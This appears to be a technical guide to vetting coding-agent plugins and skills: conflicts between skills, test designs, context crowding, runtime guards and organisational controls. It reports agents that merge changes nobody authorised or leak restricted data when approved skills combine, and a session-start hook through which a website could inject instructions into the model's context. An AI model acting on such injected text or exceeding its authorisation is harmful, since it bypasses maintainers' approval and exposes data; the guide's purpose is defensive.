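A linter can find a contradiction that never causes trouble. The most detailed evidence comes from *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which examined inconsistencies within single skills. It covered 575 skills, 488 from GitHub and 87 from a benchmark. One visualisation skill, for example, named version 6 of the D3 library in one place and version 7.9.0 in another.

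They scanned the skills with code checks and language models, then reviewed the findings by hand. They confirmed 1,182 inconsistencies, and about two thirds of the skills had at least one. In the GitHub skills, 36% of the inconsistencies were between the skill and its environment, 34% between its documentation and code, and 31% between different parts of its documentation. In the benchmark skills, the most common type, at 46%, was an over-promise, where the documentation describes something the code doesn't do.

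The researchers then chose 49 inconsistencies from the GitHub skills and built a task around each, with a script to check the result. Three models attempted every task three times without the skill, with the original skill, and with a copy in which the researchers had repaired only that inconsistency. The scores are the average share of checks passed:

| Model | No skill | Original skill | Repaired skill | Tasks better / same / worse after repair |
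|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.4% | 74.1% | 87.7% | 30 / 10 / 9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 49.8% | 70.7% | 79.2% | 26 / 9 / 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.9% | 87.0% | 89.3% | 13 / 30 / 6 |

Even a skill with a known fault was much better than no skill. Repairing the fault helped Haiku a good deal and DeepSeek very little. To find out why, the researchers paired each run that used the original skill with one that used the repaired copy, which gave 441 pairs:

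| What happened with the original skill | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The agent followed the inconsistency and failed a check that it passed after the repair | 97 (22%) |
| The inconsistency came into play, but the agent still passed the related checks | 155 (35%) |
| The agent failed a related check with both versions | 103 (23%) |
| The agent used the affected part without any effect on the result | 39 (9%) |
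| The agent read the skill but didn't use the affected part | 34 (8%) |
| The agent never read the skill | 13 (3%) |

The inconsistency therefore clearly caused a failure in 22% of the pairs. This rate can't be applied to all 1,182 findings, because only 49 were run, on tasks designed to trigger the fault. The share would probably be lower in ordinary use.

All three models read the skill in over 90% of runs, so the differences between them arose after they had read it. Haiku followed the inconsistency and failed in 30% of its runs, and DeepSeek did so in 12%. The type of fault also mattered. Over-promises accounted for 41 of the 97 failures, whereas agents recovered in 13 of the 18 runs where the documentation and code contradicted each other. Agents spent an average of 12 turns on the wrong path before recovering.

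Among the 103 pairs where the agent failed both times, the repair lowered the score in 28. A linter that rewrites plugins automatically could do similar damage, so it is better for a linter to show the developer both rules and leave the files unchanged.

The number of conflicts a linter finds between plugins is a poor measure of their risk. The linter should rank each conflict by whether an ordinary request could trigger both rules and by what would happen if the agent followed the wrong one.

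The recovery rates are less likely to carry over. An agent that follows a wrong instruction within one skill often gets an error, such as a missing function, and can try something else. In the example above, `docker push` would succeed without an error. The agent also can't notice the contradiction if it has read only one of the two skills. However, conflicts between plugins should be less common than faults within one skill, because they require two skills to apply to the same work.

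Huang and colleagues tested conflicts between skills directly by giving a model invented skills for 164 programming problems. The model solved 82% of the problems with a single skill, 72% when two skills contained hard conflicts, 78% when the conflicts were soft, and 76% when instructions were repeated. The drop with repeated instructions is a reason to keep reporting duplicates, though at low severity. Because the researchers created the conflicts deliberately, these figures measure how much harm a conflict can do but not how common such harm is.

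### Questions that the text leaves open

Some rules are too vague to compare. "Keep the Git history clean" could mean combining small commits, or never rewriting commits that others have seen. Only the first reading conflicts with a skill that forbids rewriting history. A linter should quote the sentence and report the result as "unknown". *SkillConsist* (Meng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which compares a single skill's stated behavior with its actual behavior, has such a category for cases with incomplete evidence.

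Other rules depend on facts that don't exist yet when the developer installs the plugin. One skill may require `docker push` "if all tests pass" while another forbids it "while an incident is open". The linter can't tell from the files whether both conditions will ever hold at the same time. It can still report the pair as a possible conflict and name the two conditions, so that a hook could check for them later.

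Comparing plugins in pairs also misses conflicts that need three of them:

| Plugin | Rule |
|---|---|
| A | Tag the release before building it |
| B | Build the release before testing it |
| C | Test the release before tagging it |

Any two of these rules are compatible, but no order of work satisfies all three. A linter can catch this by drawing an arrow from each step to the one that must follow it and checking for a loop. It first has to detect that "build", "compile" and "make the package" may be the same step.

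Some three-way conflicts occur only with certain names. One plugin might limit commit titles to 50 characters, a second might require the full name of the changed component, and a third might require the title of the ticket. A commit can follow all three rules only if the component name and ticket title are short enough. Other combinations of plugins are harmful even though their rules don't contradict each other. *CoSA* (2026) looks for policy violations of this kind by running skills together and separately.

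## Testing the installed plugins together

A linter can find two rules that contradict each other, but it can't predict which skills a model will open or what the agent will do after reading them. Running the agent with all the plugins installed shows both. It can also show the effect of a plugin that the agent never uses, because a skill's name and description can change an agent's behaviour just by being in the context (Zhang, 2026, *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*).

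Microsoft's *How to diagnose conflicts between AI agent extensions* (2026) reports that an extension that consistently improves results on its own can make them worse when just one other extension is installed. It gives no figures for this, but it describes a practical way to track down such problems.

### Adding and removing plugins one at a time

The procedure, which Microsoft published in June 2026, measures lift: how much better the agent does with an extension than with none. It has three steps:

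1. Run a set of test tasks with no plugins. The share of runs that pass is the baseline.
2. Add one plugin, run the same tasks again, and continue until the set is complete.
3. If adding a plugin lowers the pass rate, remove the others one at a time and repeat the tasks. Test the new plugin alone as well.

Suppose that a developer tests three of the invented plugins from earlier sections and gets these results:

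| Installed plugins | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| `release-helper` | 70% |
| `release-helper`, `style-guard` | 75% |
| `release-helper`, `style-guard`, `bug-hunter` | 62% |
| `style-guard`, `bug-hunter` | 58% |
| `release-helper`, `bug-hunter` | 74% |
| `bug-hunter` | 70% |

Removing `style-guard` restores the pass rate, but removing `release-helper` does not. Since `bug-hunter` also does well alone, the problem is a conflict between the two code reviewers, `bug-hunter` and `style-guard`. The developer can fix it by editing one plugin's instructions or by uninstalling one of them.

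If removing either plugin had helped, the likelier cause would have been a full context window. Every plugin's descriptions take up space there, and past some total, adding anything makes results worse. The remedy would then be to install fewer plugins or shorten their descriptions, not to reword a rule.

Microsoft sums up the state of the whole set as its net lift:

```
net lift = result with all plugins - result with no plugins
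```

In its example, one plugin adds 15% alone and another adds 12%, but together they add only 10%, which is 17 points less than the sum of their separate gains. Some of that shortfall could be harmless, because the gains overlap when two plugins fix the same failures. Comparing the pair with the better plugin alone is more informative. A developer who already has the first plugin would go from +15% to +10% by installing the second, a loss of 5 points.

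The article also describes a joint gain of 20% as a sign that the two extensions reinforce each other, but by its own arithmetic the joint gain would have to exceed 27% to show that.

An install-time check can run the tasks with the current plugins, then again with the new one added, and start removing plugins only if the results drop. With ten plugins already installed, removing them one at a time takes ten more rounds of tests. If the new plugin conflicts with only one of them, removing half of the remaining candidates each round would find it in about four.

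### How many runs it takes

An agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time with nothing changed. The number of runs needed to detect a drop depends mostly on its size. For a pass rate that falls from p₁ to p₂, a standard approximation is:

```
runs per installation = 7.85 × [p₁(1 - p₁) + p₂(1 - p₂)] / (p₁ - p₂)²
```

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop and a 5% chance of a false alarm. For a fall from 80% to 70%, the sum in brackets is 0.16 + 0.21 = 0.37. Dividing by 0.01 and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 290 runs with the new plugin and another 290 without it.

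| Pass rate without and with the new plugin | Runs per installation |
|---|---|
| 80% and 40% | About 20 |
| 80% and 60% | About 80 |
| 80% and 70% | About 290 |
| 80% and 75% | About 1,090 |

Runs in Yan and colleagues' experiments averaged about five minutes. At that rate, detecting the 10-point drop would take roughly 49 hours of agent time. A marketplace or a large company might run that test on a popular combination, but a developer installing one plugin can realistically look only for large effects.

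Published comparisons sometimes use far fewer runs than this. *Eta Given Delta* (2026) removed tool servers from an agent and ran 25 trajectories with each version. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 8 with all the servers, 9 with only the one that reads system logs, and 6 with none. The paper concludes that the log server is useful, which is plausible because the tasks were about monitoring systems. But the 12-point gap between 9 and 6 passes has a 95% interval of roughly −13 to +37 points, so these runs alone can't show whether the server helped.

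A simple precaution is to measure the same installation twice before changing anything. Giampieri (2026), in *Cortex*, did this while developing a tool that tests additions to a coding agent's instructions. The two measurements of an identical set differed by 3.3 points, so a drop of that size after installing a plugin would be weak evidence that the plugin caused it.

Giampieri's tool runs each task several times with and without an item and compares the results task by task. This keeps a hard task from distorting the comparison, because the task is equally hard with or without the item. Running several tasks is also better than repeating one, which measures only the item's effect on that task.

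The tool also records whether each item entered the agent's context. In one removal test, it still kept a useless skill that the agent had never opened, because two tasks happened to pass less often without it. A drop in pass rate after removing an unopened skill could come from losing the skill's description, but it should be confirmed with another round of runs.

The sound comparison is between runs with the plugin installed and runs without it. Using this record to compare runs in which the agent used the plugin with runs in which it didn't could mislead the developer. Zhang warns that the agent itself determines which runs fall into each group, so one group may contain harder tasks.

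Ruling out rare failures takes many runs. In *Skill Roulette*, Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) wanted to be confident that an agent invokes a relevant skill more than 95% of the time. If the true rate were exactly 95%, the chance of n invocations in a row would be 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 59, so they required 60 runs without a miss. The same calculation applies to prohibitions. After 60 runs without a forbidden `docker push`, the agent could still break the ban in nearly one run in twenty.

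### Crowding

Installing more plugins can make an agent perform worse even if no two of them conflict. Song and Wei (2026), in *More Skills, Worse Agents?*, compared agents that had only the skills known to help with a task to agents that had those skills as part of a larger library. The pass rate was 8 points lower with 52 skills, 14 points lower with 102, and 21 points lower with 202 (95% interval 15 to 27).

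The two models failed in different ways. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 26 points, mostly because it used skills less often. The share of runs in which it opened none rose from 19% to 66%. Sonnet 4.6 lost 15 points and usually still opened a skill, but in 14% of runs at least one of its choices was wrong. In a task that involved counting coins in a video, the agent chose a skill called `video-frame-extraction` over the more useful ones in all 26 runs.

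The 21-point figure is at the high end for ordinary use, because Song and Wei included only combinations of task and model in which the skills had raised the pass rate by at least 4 points. Every case therefore started with a gain that could be lost. The result for Sonnet is also less certain than the average, because the interval for its total drop included zero when the researchers split each model's drop by cause.

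Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, kept 82 tasks and their useful skills fixed and added irrelevant skills. These are the averages for three open-weight models:

| Irrelevant skills added | Useful skills that the agent opened | Runs in which it opened no skill | Tasks solved within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.6% | 9.3% | 51.6% |
| 10 | 68.2% | 12.7% | 54.3% |
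| 100 | 53.3% | 27.3% | 49.4% |
| 1,000 | 27.4% | 51.6% | 38.6% |

Few developers have 1,000 skills, so the middle rows are the relevant ones. With 100 extra skills, agents missed nearly half of the useful skills, yet they solved almost as many tasks as before.

When the models only had to choose skills from the list of 1,000, they still picked 73.9% of the useful ones. They overlooked useful skills when they had to choose while also doing the task.

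In a smaller test on ten tasks, Liu and colleagues replaced the names, descriptions and locations of the 1,000 irrelevant skills with meaningless placeholders. The share of useful skills that agents opened rose from 18.6% to 63.9%, close to the 73.5% without any extra skills. The placeholders were about as long as the original text, so the meaning of that text must have caused most of the harm.

This complicates Microsoft's choice between a pairwise conflict and a full context window. Plugins can distract the model with descriptions of tasks the user hasn't requested, even when no two plugins conflict and the context window has plenty of space. In that case, disabling plugins the current project doesn't need may help more than shortening their descriptions. A tester can separate the effects with a control similar to one in *SkillCenter* (2026), which gave agents irrelevant skills of matching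 length. If an irrelevant plugin of the same size causes the same drop in performance as the new plugin, the new plugin's rules are probably not the cause.

Studies differ on how many skills can be installed before performance drops. *Skill-Use* (2026) tested libraries of 1, 10, 20 and 30 skills and found the main drop at ten, with little change after that. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, cites an older test in which accuracy was still 92% with 64 skills but fell to 64% with 256 skills. It attributes such differences to description length, overlap between skills and how the host searches for them.

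The evidence that longer tool lists make models less accurate is weaker than it may look. Sahu cites a fall in accuracy from 93.1% to 87.1%, which comes from *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 either a short list, averaging 2.2 tools, or a list that always had five. The percentages count only requests for which the right tool was on the list, and the short list left it out more often. Over all requests, the model chose correctly slightly more often with five tools (73.3% against 71.7%). The experiment shows that extra tools can confuse a model, but also that hiding tools can remove the one it needs.

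Newer models have this problem too. Liu and colleagues repeated their main test on 37 tasks with three proprietary models. With 1,000 irrelevant skills present, the share of useful skills opened fell from 81% to 31% for Claude Opus 4.6, from 77% to 43% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 76% to 49% for GPT-5.4. *SkillCoach* (2026) tested a group of agents that included Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found that distracting skills lowered the results of most of them. Yan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 and two GPT-5.6 models in their similar-skill tests in Codex, which added just one competing skill.

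Evidence on the models of late 2026 is still limited. Lee and colleagues have designed a study of Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, with 20,400 planned runs and pools of up to 140 skills, but have not published any results yet.

A stronger model may also get less from its plugins. Giampieri's tool built a set of rules and skills that raised Haiku 4.5's pass rate on a project's conventions by 66.7 points. The same set added only 5.6 points for Claude Sonnet 5, because it already followed most of the conventions. A team should repeat its tests after changing models, since a plugin that was worth its space in the list may no longer be.

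### Tests for each plugin's own requirements

Task success is a poor indicator of plugin problems because capable agents find ways around a missing skill. When 1,000 irrelevant skills were added, Claude Opus 4.6 opened less than half as many useful skills, but the share of tasks it solved within three attempts only fell from 64.9% to 62.2%. In a starker example from *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 normally passed 35 or 36 of 45 coding tasks in Claude Code, and still passed between 34 and 37 when either the file-editing tools or the shell was removed.

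A test that hardly reacts to the loss of the shell won't react to the loss of a rule about changelogs. The tasks therefore have to include checks for what each plugin specifically requires, like the core functions that Yan and colleagues scored. Here is what this could look like for three of the invented plugins:

| Request | Did the agent finish the task? | Did it meet the plugin's requirement? |
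|---|---|---|
| "Write a changelog for last month" | The file lists the merged pull requests | `release-helper`: there is no new tag or commit |
| "Review my changes" | The reply names the bug that the tester planted | `style-guard`: no file has changed |
| "Prepare a release of the payments service" | The release branch exists | `release-policy`: no image has reached the test registry |

The requests don't name any plugin, because the test should show what the model chooses by itself. The repository and registry are disposable copies, so a failed test does no damage. Short scripts can check every item except perhaps the reply about the bug, and testers can reuse them whenever they add another plugin.

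The best requirements to test are those the agent meets only with the plugin, because a requirement it meets anyway can't show that the plugin has stopped working. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) describes a skill for Hugging Face's command-line program. Without the skill, the agent reliably typed the old command, `huggingface-cli`, but with it the agent switched to the new one, `hf`. If the agent went back to the old command after another plugin was installed, the tester would know that the skill had stopped working.

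Averages over many requirements can hide large changes too. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) ran coding agents with and without individual skills and found that the overall pass ratio barely moved, from 76.59% to 76.93%, but results for single requirements sometimes rose or fell by 50 points or more. With one skill for writing GitHub workflows, Haiku 4.5's pass rate on three of ten requirements fell from at least 75% to at most 12.5%. The report to the developer should therefore list each requirement separately and put broken prohibitions at the top, even if the average rose.

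### Approved plugins that break policy together

With some combinations of plugins, the agent finishes the task and follows every skill's instructions but still does something that nobody authorised. Suppose one plugin has a skill, `check-update`, that rates updates to software libraries, and another has a skill, `merge-ready`, that merges any change with clearance. The agent asks for a rating, gets "low risk", and treats it as clearance to merge. The rating was only an assessment, and no maintainer approved the merge, but neither skill contains a false statement or a forbidden command.

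Plugins can also expose restricted information when used together. If one plugin reads customer records and another posts session logs publicly, the records can end up in the public logs without their original restrictions.

*CoSA* measured how often agents break policy in this kind of setting. The researchers assembled four pools of 49 to 73 public skills for recruiting, finance, IT and general business, and kept only skills that had passed individual security checks. Five models carried out 288 tasks in three hosts. A language model then judged each run, counting a violation only if restricted information reached the wrong destination, an unauthorised change was saved, or an unauthorised program started.

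Agents violated policy in 1,513 of 4,320 runs, or 35.02%. The researchers built each task around one of these three risks, so daily work shouldn't be expected to produce the same rate. The count also includes violations that the model alone may have caused. Still, the result is strong evidence that approving skills one by one doesn't make an agent's work compliant.

A larger pool was not in itself more dangerous. In OpenClaw, the rate fell from 31.94% to 26.39% after the researchers added randomly sampled harmless skills, though they tried only one random sample. Skills chosen to interact badly with the existing pool did raise the rate, even though each of them passed the individual checks.

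Scanning the pool as a set gave little warning of this. Cisco's scanner, which can check for risky links between skills, raised one high-severity alert for each original pool. After the chosen additions, the number of severe alerts had not changed in any of the four pools, but violations had increased in every combination of pool and host. A set-level scan can still show where data might leak, but an unchanged alert count is not evidence that a new plugin is safe.

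Tests of the installed plugins together should therefore include requests that the agent lacks permission to complete. For the two skills above, a tester could ask the agent to "deal with the open library updates" in a repository where no maintainer has approved anything. The agent passes if it rates the updates and stops before merging them.

### Checks before consequential actions

No set of tests can cover every request, so some checks have to run while the agent works. The *CoSA* researchers built a guard for this. Like the first-read guard for competing skills, it is a hook, but it runs before the agent sends data out, makes a lasting change or executes code. It asks two questions:

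- **Information flow**: may this information go to this destination, given where it came from and why the agent had it?
- **Authorisation**: has someone with the authority to do so approved this action on this target?

Fixed rules handle the clear cases, and a language model, GPT-5, interprets ambiguous evidence. The guard can allow the action, block it, ask for confirmation or report an error. The action goes ahead only if the answer is "allow". For the library update, the guard's record could read:

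```
Action:         merge pull request 418
Evidence:       rating "low risk" from check-update
Flow:           pass; no information leaves the repository
Authorisation:  fail; no approval from a maintainer
Result:         ask for confirmation
```

The guard has to trace the evidence back to its source. If it checked only for the word "cleared" in the agent's latest message, it could make the same mistake as the agent. It also has to compare the approved target with the actual one, because approval to merge one pull request doesn't cover another.

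The researchers tested the guard on 72 recruiting tasks in OpenClaw with all five models. They used the pool that included the chosen additions, so the violation rate without the guard was high. The guard reduced violations from 235 of 360 runs (65.28%) to 24 (6.67%). On matching tasks with the required approvals in place, agents completed 65.00% of the permitted work with the guard and 66.67% without it. The guard wrongly blocked something in 12 of these 360 runs (3.33%).

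The average completion rate stayed steady, but results differed between models. All the false blocks occurred with DeepSeek-V4 and MiniMax-M3, which each completed 8.33 points less of the permitted work. Qwen3.6 completed 8.33 points more, which offset one of those decreases in the average.

The guard also contributed less than the fall in violations suggests. In 221 of the 360 guarded runs, the agent never produced an effective risky action, so the guard had nothing to block. It blocked the risk in 115 of the other 139 runs, or 82.7%. Even if all 115 would otherwise have been violations, blocking explains only about half of the drop of 211 violations. Qwen3.6 had no violations, but 70 of its 72 runs contained no effective risky action.

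The test covered one kind of business task on one host, and none involved releasing software. For other teams, 82.7% is therefore a first estimate, especially for a coding agent whose approvals are scattered across pull requests and chat messages. The guard was weakest against data leaks, which got past it in 14 of the 63 runs where an agent produced one. A team that handles customer data should therefore also restrict the network addresses its agents can reach, because a network rule doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

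## Deciding what to block, what to warn about and what to approve

A policy has to set the order of the checks, the default response to each finding and who may overrule that response. The response has to vary because developers would have hardly any plugins if every finding blocked installation, and they would soon stop reading warnings if every finding led only to a warning.

### The running order

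The source check comes first because every later result applies only to the files the checker examined. If the checker scanned `release-helper` and then found that the files didn't match the pinned commit, the scan would be worthless.

The contents check comes second because some later checks run the plugin's code or give its text to a language model. Comparing names takes almost no time, so the checker can do it while the scanner runs. But it shouldn't prompt the developer about a name until the scan has finished without blocking the plugin.

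The check for overlapping jobs comes before the check for contradictory rules because choosing between two skills can remove the contradictions between them. If the team keeps `draft-notes` and drops another changelog skill, nobody has to reconcile their formats. The test of the whole set comes last because it runs the plugin and can take hours.

A refusal ends the process immediately. The checker should collect all other findings in one message, because a developer who gets five dialogs in a row will probably click through them. If someone edits the plugin's files to fix a problem, their hash changes and the checks start over.

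| Finding | Default action | Who may overrule it | What triggers a recheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| The files differ from the pinned commit | Refuse | Nobody | A fresh download |
| The marketplace is not on the organisation's list | Refuse | The list's administrator | A change to the list or the source |
| The name resembles another publisher's plugin | Ask which one the developer meant | The developer | A new name or owner |
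| A script sends a credential to an unrelated server | Hold | A reviewer who didn't request the plugin | A new commit or scanner version |
| The plugin adds a hook or tool server | Hold until someone has read it | The team's plugin reviewer | A change to the hook, catalogue entry or tool list |
| A new skill would hide an existing one | Ask, and keep the existing one meanwhile | The existing skill's owner | A host update or another new skill |
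| Two skills share a name, but both load | Record it without a warning | The developer | A host update or another new skill |
| Two skills do the same job | Ask, with the older one as the default | The team for shared skills, otherwise the developer | A change to either SKILL.md |
| A skill contradicts a prohibition | Enforce the prohibition with a permission rule | The rule's owner | A change to either text |
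| An existing plugin's requirement fails in the joint test | Repeat the test, then hold if it fails again | The team | A new model, host version or plugin |

In an automated run, the checker should treat "ask" as "hold" and leave the installation as it is. It should also hold a plugin if it can't determine what a hook does.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose that 1% of plugins are malicious and that a scanner catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of harmless plugins. These figures are illustrative and don't describe any particular scanner. Out of 1,000 plugins:

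```
malicious and flagged:          1,000 × 1%  × 90% =  9
harmless and flagged:           1,000 × 99% × 5%  = 49.5
share of alarms that are real:  9 / (9 + 49.5)    = 15%
```

About 85% of the scanner's alarms are false, even though it is right about most plugins, so an alarm should usually lead to a hold and a closer look, not a permanent refusal. How likely an alarm is to be real also depends on the marketplace the plugin comes from. With the same scanner, 3.5% of alarms would be real in a marketplace where 0.2% of plugins are malicious, compared with 71% in one where an attacker's campaign had raised that share to 12%.

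A clean result is more informative. It would lower the chance that a plugin is malicious from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 940.

A second check can help the reviewer decide what to read first. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 77% of the plugins that both checks flagged would be malicious. Real scanners probably share some mistakes, since both can wrongly flag an unusual but harmless plugin.

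A developer who installs ten plugins a year would get a false alarm from this scanner about once every two years, which is easy to tolerate. Overlap warnings would be far more frequent. Yan and colleagues estimated that 23.5% of installed skills sit alongside another skill that does the same job. If each skill in a new plugin independently had that chance of overlapping with another, a plugin with eight skills would trigger at least one overlap warning 88% of the time.

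Name warnings can be just as repetitive. Apache Magpie, a collection of 70 skills for running open-source projects, comes as one large plugin or ten smaller ones. A Claude Code user who has the large plugin and adds the smaller one for release management gets ten skills twice. Both copies of each skill load because their full names differ, so ten collision warnings would be correct but not very helpful. A single message could say that the user already has these skills and that the second set takes up about 2,900 tokens on every turn.

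Kapner argues that in software repositories, a failed check that doesn't block a change is "a warning everyone learns to ignore". This is an engineer's judgement, not a measurement, but it is a good reason to warn only when the checker can identify a consequence. A developer can act on "`/setup` will now run a different skill" but not on "duplicate name: setup". A team can also record how often each warning changes someone's decision and remove those that never do.

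### A thirteenth plugin

Suppose that a team uses Claude Code with twelve plugins, including the invented `release-helper`, `release-policy` and `test-runner`. A developer asks for a thirteenth, `ship-it`, because it can roll back a failed release:

```
ship-it/                  (github:example-dev/ship-it)
├── skills/
│   ├── roll-back/
│   │   └── SKILL.md      line 22: "Restore the old image with `docker push`."
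│   ├── write-changelog/
│   │   └── SKILL.md      "Writes a changelog from merged pull requests."
│   └── setup/
│       └── SKILL.md      "Prepares a project for releases."
├── hooks/
│   └── hooks.json        at session start: run scripts/tips.sh
└── scripts/
    └── tips.sh
```

The checks lead to these decisions:

| Check | Finding | Decision | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | The files match the pinned commit; the publisher has no other plugins | Continue | Whether the publisher is honest |
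| Contents | The hook prints text from the publisher's website | Remove the hook | Whether the scan missed anything else |
| Names | `test-runner` also has a skill called `setup` | Keep both under their full names | Which one `/setup` would run |
| Jobs | `write-changelog` does the same job as `draft-notes` | Keep only `draft-notes` | Whether anyone has a personal changelog skill |
| Rules | `release-policy` forbids `docker push` | Keep the ban and edit line 22 | Whether the model finds another way to publish an image |
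| Whole set | All 20 test rollbacks succeed | Accept, but have a person watch each rollback | How often a rollback would fail in practice |

The reviewer reads `tips.sh` because of the scanner's alarm and finds nothing malicious in it. But Apache Magpie explains that Claude Code adds the output of a successful session-start hook to the model's context. Anyone who controlled the publisher's website could therefore give the model new instructions in every session without changing the pinned commit.

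The name collision needs only a small correction. The reviewer changes the command `/setup` to `/test-runner:setup` in the team's guide for new colleagues. The other developers don't need a warning.

The two changelog skills aren't equivalent, because only `draft-notes` forbids tags and commits. The person responsible for releases decides that the build server must remain the only way to publish images. The team could refuse `ship-it`, but it still wants the rest of the rollback skill.

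If the licence permits it, the team copies the plugin into its private marketplace. It then deletes the hook and `write-changelog`, and replaces line 22 with an instruction to ask the build server for the previous image. The edited copy has a new hash, so the team runs all the checks again. A permission rule denies `docker push` in case the model tries it anyway.

The team then tests the copy with the other twelve plugins in a disposable project, which also shows whether `draft-notes` still leaves tags and commits alone. Twenty successful rollbacks are encouraging, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. Since a real rollback happens during an outage, it is reasonable to have someone watch it.

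The main drawback of the private copy is that it won't receive the publisher's fixes unless someone merges them and repeats the checks. If the team needs a rollback only twice a year, writing its own short skill may take less work.

### Controls that organisations have now

An organisation can deploy managed settings, which developers can't override in their own settings files. The most important one for plugins in Claude Code is `strictKnownMarketplaces`, a list of permitted marketplaces. According to Anthropic's *Settings reference*, Claude Code checks marketplaces against this list before every installation and update, so an unlisted marketplace can't supply plugins even if a developer added it before the policy. Plugin folders in the skills directories normally load without an install command, but setting any such list blocks them unless the organisation explicitly allows them.

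Copilot has a setting with the same name. In June 2026, GitHub announced it as a public preview in Copilot CLI and VS Code for users with a Business or Enterprise licence.

For Codex, an organisation controls plugins in its ChatGPT workspace and other features in a file called `requirements.toml`. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* describes the workspace controls, and OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes the file as it was in June 2026. The main equivalents are:

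| Aim | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Limit where plugins come from | `strictKnownMarketplaces` | No marketplace list described in June 2026; workspace settings control which plugins members can install |
| Turn off one plugin for everyone | Set it to `false` under `enabledPlugins` | Disable it in the workspace |
| Skip hooks from ordinary plugins | `allowManagedHooksOnly` | `allow_managed_hooks_only` |
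| Limit tool servers | `allowedMcpServers` with `allowManagedMcpServersOnly` | `mcp_servers`, which matches both name and identity |

OpenAI's *Build plugins* adds a setting, `plugin_sharing = false`, that stops members from sharing their own plugins through the workspace.

A marketplace list does not restrict individual plugins within a permitted marketplace. Anthropic notes that a marketplace entry can install a plugin by running a command on the developer's machine, although Claude Code shows the developer the command first. To prevent this, an organisation also has to set `disableCommandPluginSources`. Anthropic also says that, despite the hook setting, a plugin's hooks still run if managed settings force that plugin on.

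A stricter setting, `strictPluginOnlyCustomization`, can stop Claude Code from loading personal and project skills. It would have blocked the fork in the self-improvement case, but also the project's own skill the developer wanted. An organisation that uses it needs to distribute its project skills as plugins or managed skills.

Even correct settings may not take effect in every session. According to Anthropic's *Managed settings*, Claude Code by default applies the highest-ranked source of policy and ignores most of the others. A marketplace list in a file on the machine could therefore have no effect if the organisation also sends settings from its web console. The `/status` command shows which source Claude Code used and, in recent versions, which it skipped. A developer with administrator rights can edit a policy stored on the machine, and that policy doesn't apply to other coding agents.

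Codex continues without the cloud policy if it has no valid saved copy and can't fetch a new one. Claude Code has an optional setting, `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh`, that makes the command-line program exit if it can't fetch the current settings.

Organisations can also distribute plugins centrally. Anthropic's *Manage plugins for your organization* gives four options for each plugin: unavailable, available, installed by default or required. A developer can't disable a required plugin in Claude Code, so a harmful hook in one would run on every member's machine that syncs it. The console has some gaps that an administrator should know about:

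- It doesn't recheck marketplaces that someone added before the organisation set its lists.
- It doesn't compare uploaded plugins with the lists.
- If a member's groups have different settings for a plugin, the most permissive one applies.
- An uploaded plugin replaces an existing one of the same name.

A private marketplace is safest when its catalogue pins each plugin to a commit. The catalogue itself can only be pinned to a branch or tag, according to Anthropic, so the organisation has to protect the repository that contains it. Kapner recommends blocking direct pushes, requiring a second person's review with no exceptions for administrators, and requiring two reviewers for the most sensitive files. These rules suit third-party skills in a project's repository too. On GitHub, a CODEOWNERS file could name the required reviewers:

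```
/.claude/skills/          @example-org/plugin-reviewers
/.claude/settings.json    @example-org/plugin-reviewers
/plugin-lock.json         @example-org/plugin-reviewers
```

Repository rules protect the shared files but not each developer's setup. Anthropic says a teammate can override the shared settings with a local file that never enters the repository. If the organisation must block a plugin, the block therefore belongs in managed settings.

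An inventory shows what these controls have missed. Anthropic's console lists the skills and plugins that an organisation governs, with their source, version and number of recent users, but it doesn't show the files of those that members created. StepSecurity, which sells a tool for monitoring developers' machines, describes a broader inventory covering personal folders, repositories and plugins. It marks skills that contain code, hooks or embedded shell commands, and counts the different versions of each SKILL.md across the organisation.

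That count would probably have revealed the fork, since its text presumably differed from the project's, but it couldn't have shown which copy was the right one. A copy with the original SKILL.md and an altered script would also count as identical, so an inventory should hash the whole skill folder.

### Who should run each check

| Party | What it can see | What it can't see | Suitable checks |
|---|---|---|---|
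| Marketplace | Every release and the publisher's history | What else a developer has installed | Publisher, scan and sandbox run |
| Host | The exact files and everything installed on the machine | The organisation's intentions | Hashes, names and enforcement |
| Organisation | Its own rules and an inventory of its machines | Changes since the last inventory, and outside contributors' machines | Permitted sources, reviews and contradictory rules |
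| Developer | Which plugin and result they want | Problems that take expert review to find | Choices between similar plugins |

A marketplace can scan a release once for all its users, but it can't check whether the plugin conflicts with the others on a particular machine. Only the host or the organisation has a list of what is installed there, and the host's list is more current because the host reads the plugin folders directly. For an open-source project with contributors around the world, the host may be the only party that can check for conflicts.

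A marketplace's approval can still save an organisation some work if the organisation knows what the approval covers. OpenAI gives its Verified badge to plugins it has reviewed for quality, reliability and usefulness, and says the badge doesn't replace an organisation's own security review.

The marketplace should publish its scan result with a file hash, the organisation should set the policy, and the host should check each plugin against both and enforce the policy. Developers should only have to answer questions about preferences, because someone trying to finish a task is in a poor position to judge a suspicious script.

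### The case for light rules

If 200 developers each request six plugins a year and each review takes half an hour, reviewing all 1,200 requests would take 600 hours. With the illustrative scanner above, reviewing only the flagged plugins would take about 35 hours, but about one malicious plugin a year would get through without a review. Whether reviewing the rest is worth another 565 hours depends on what the developers' machines can access. Reusing an approval when another team requests the same commit would save time without reducing scrutiny.

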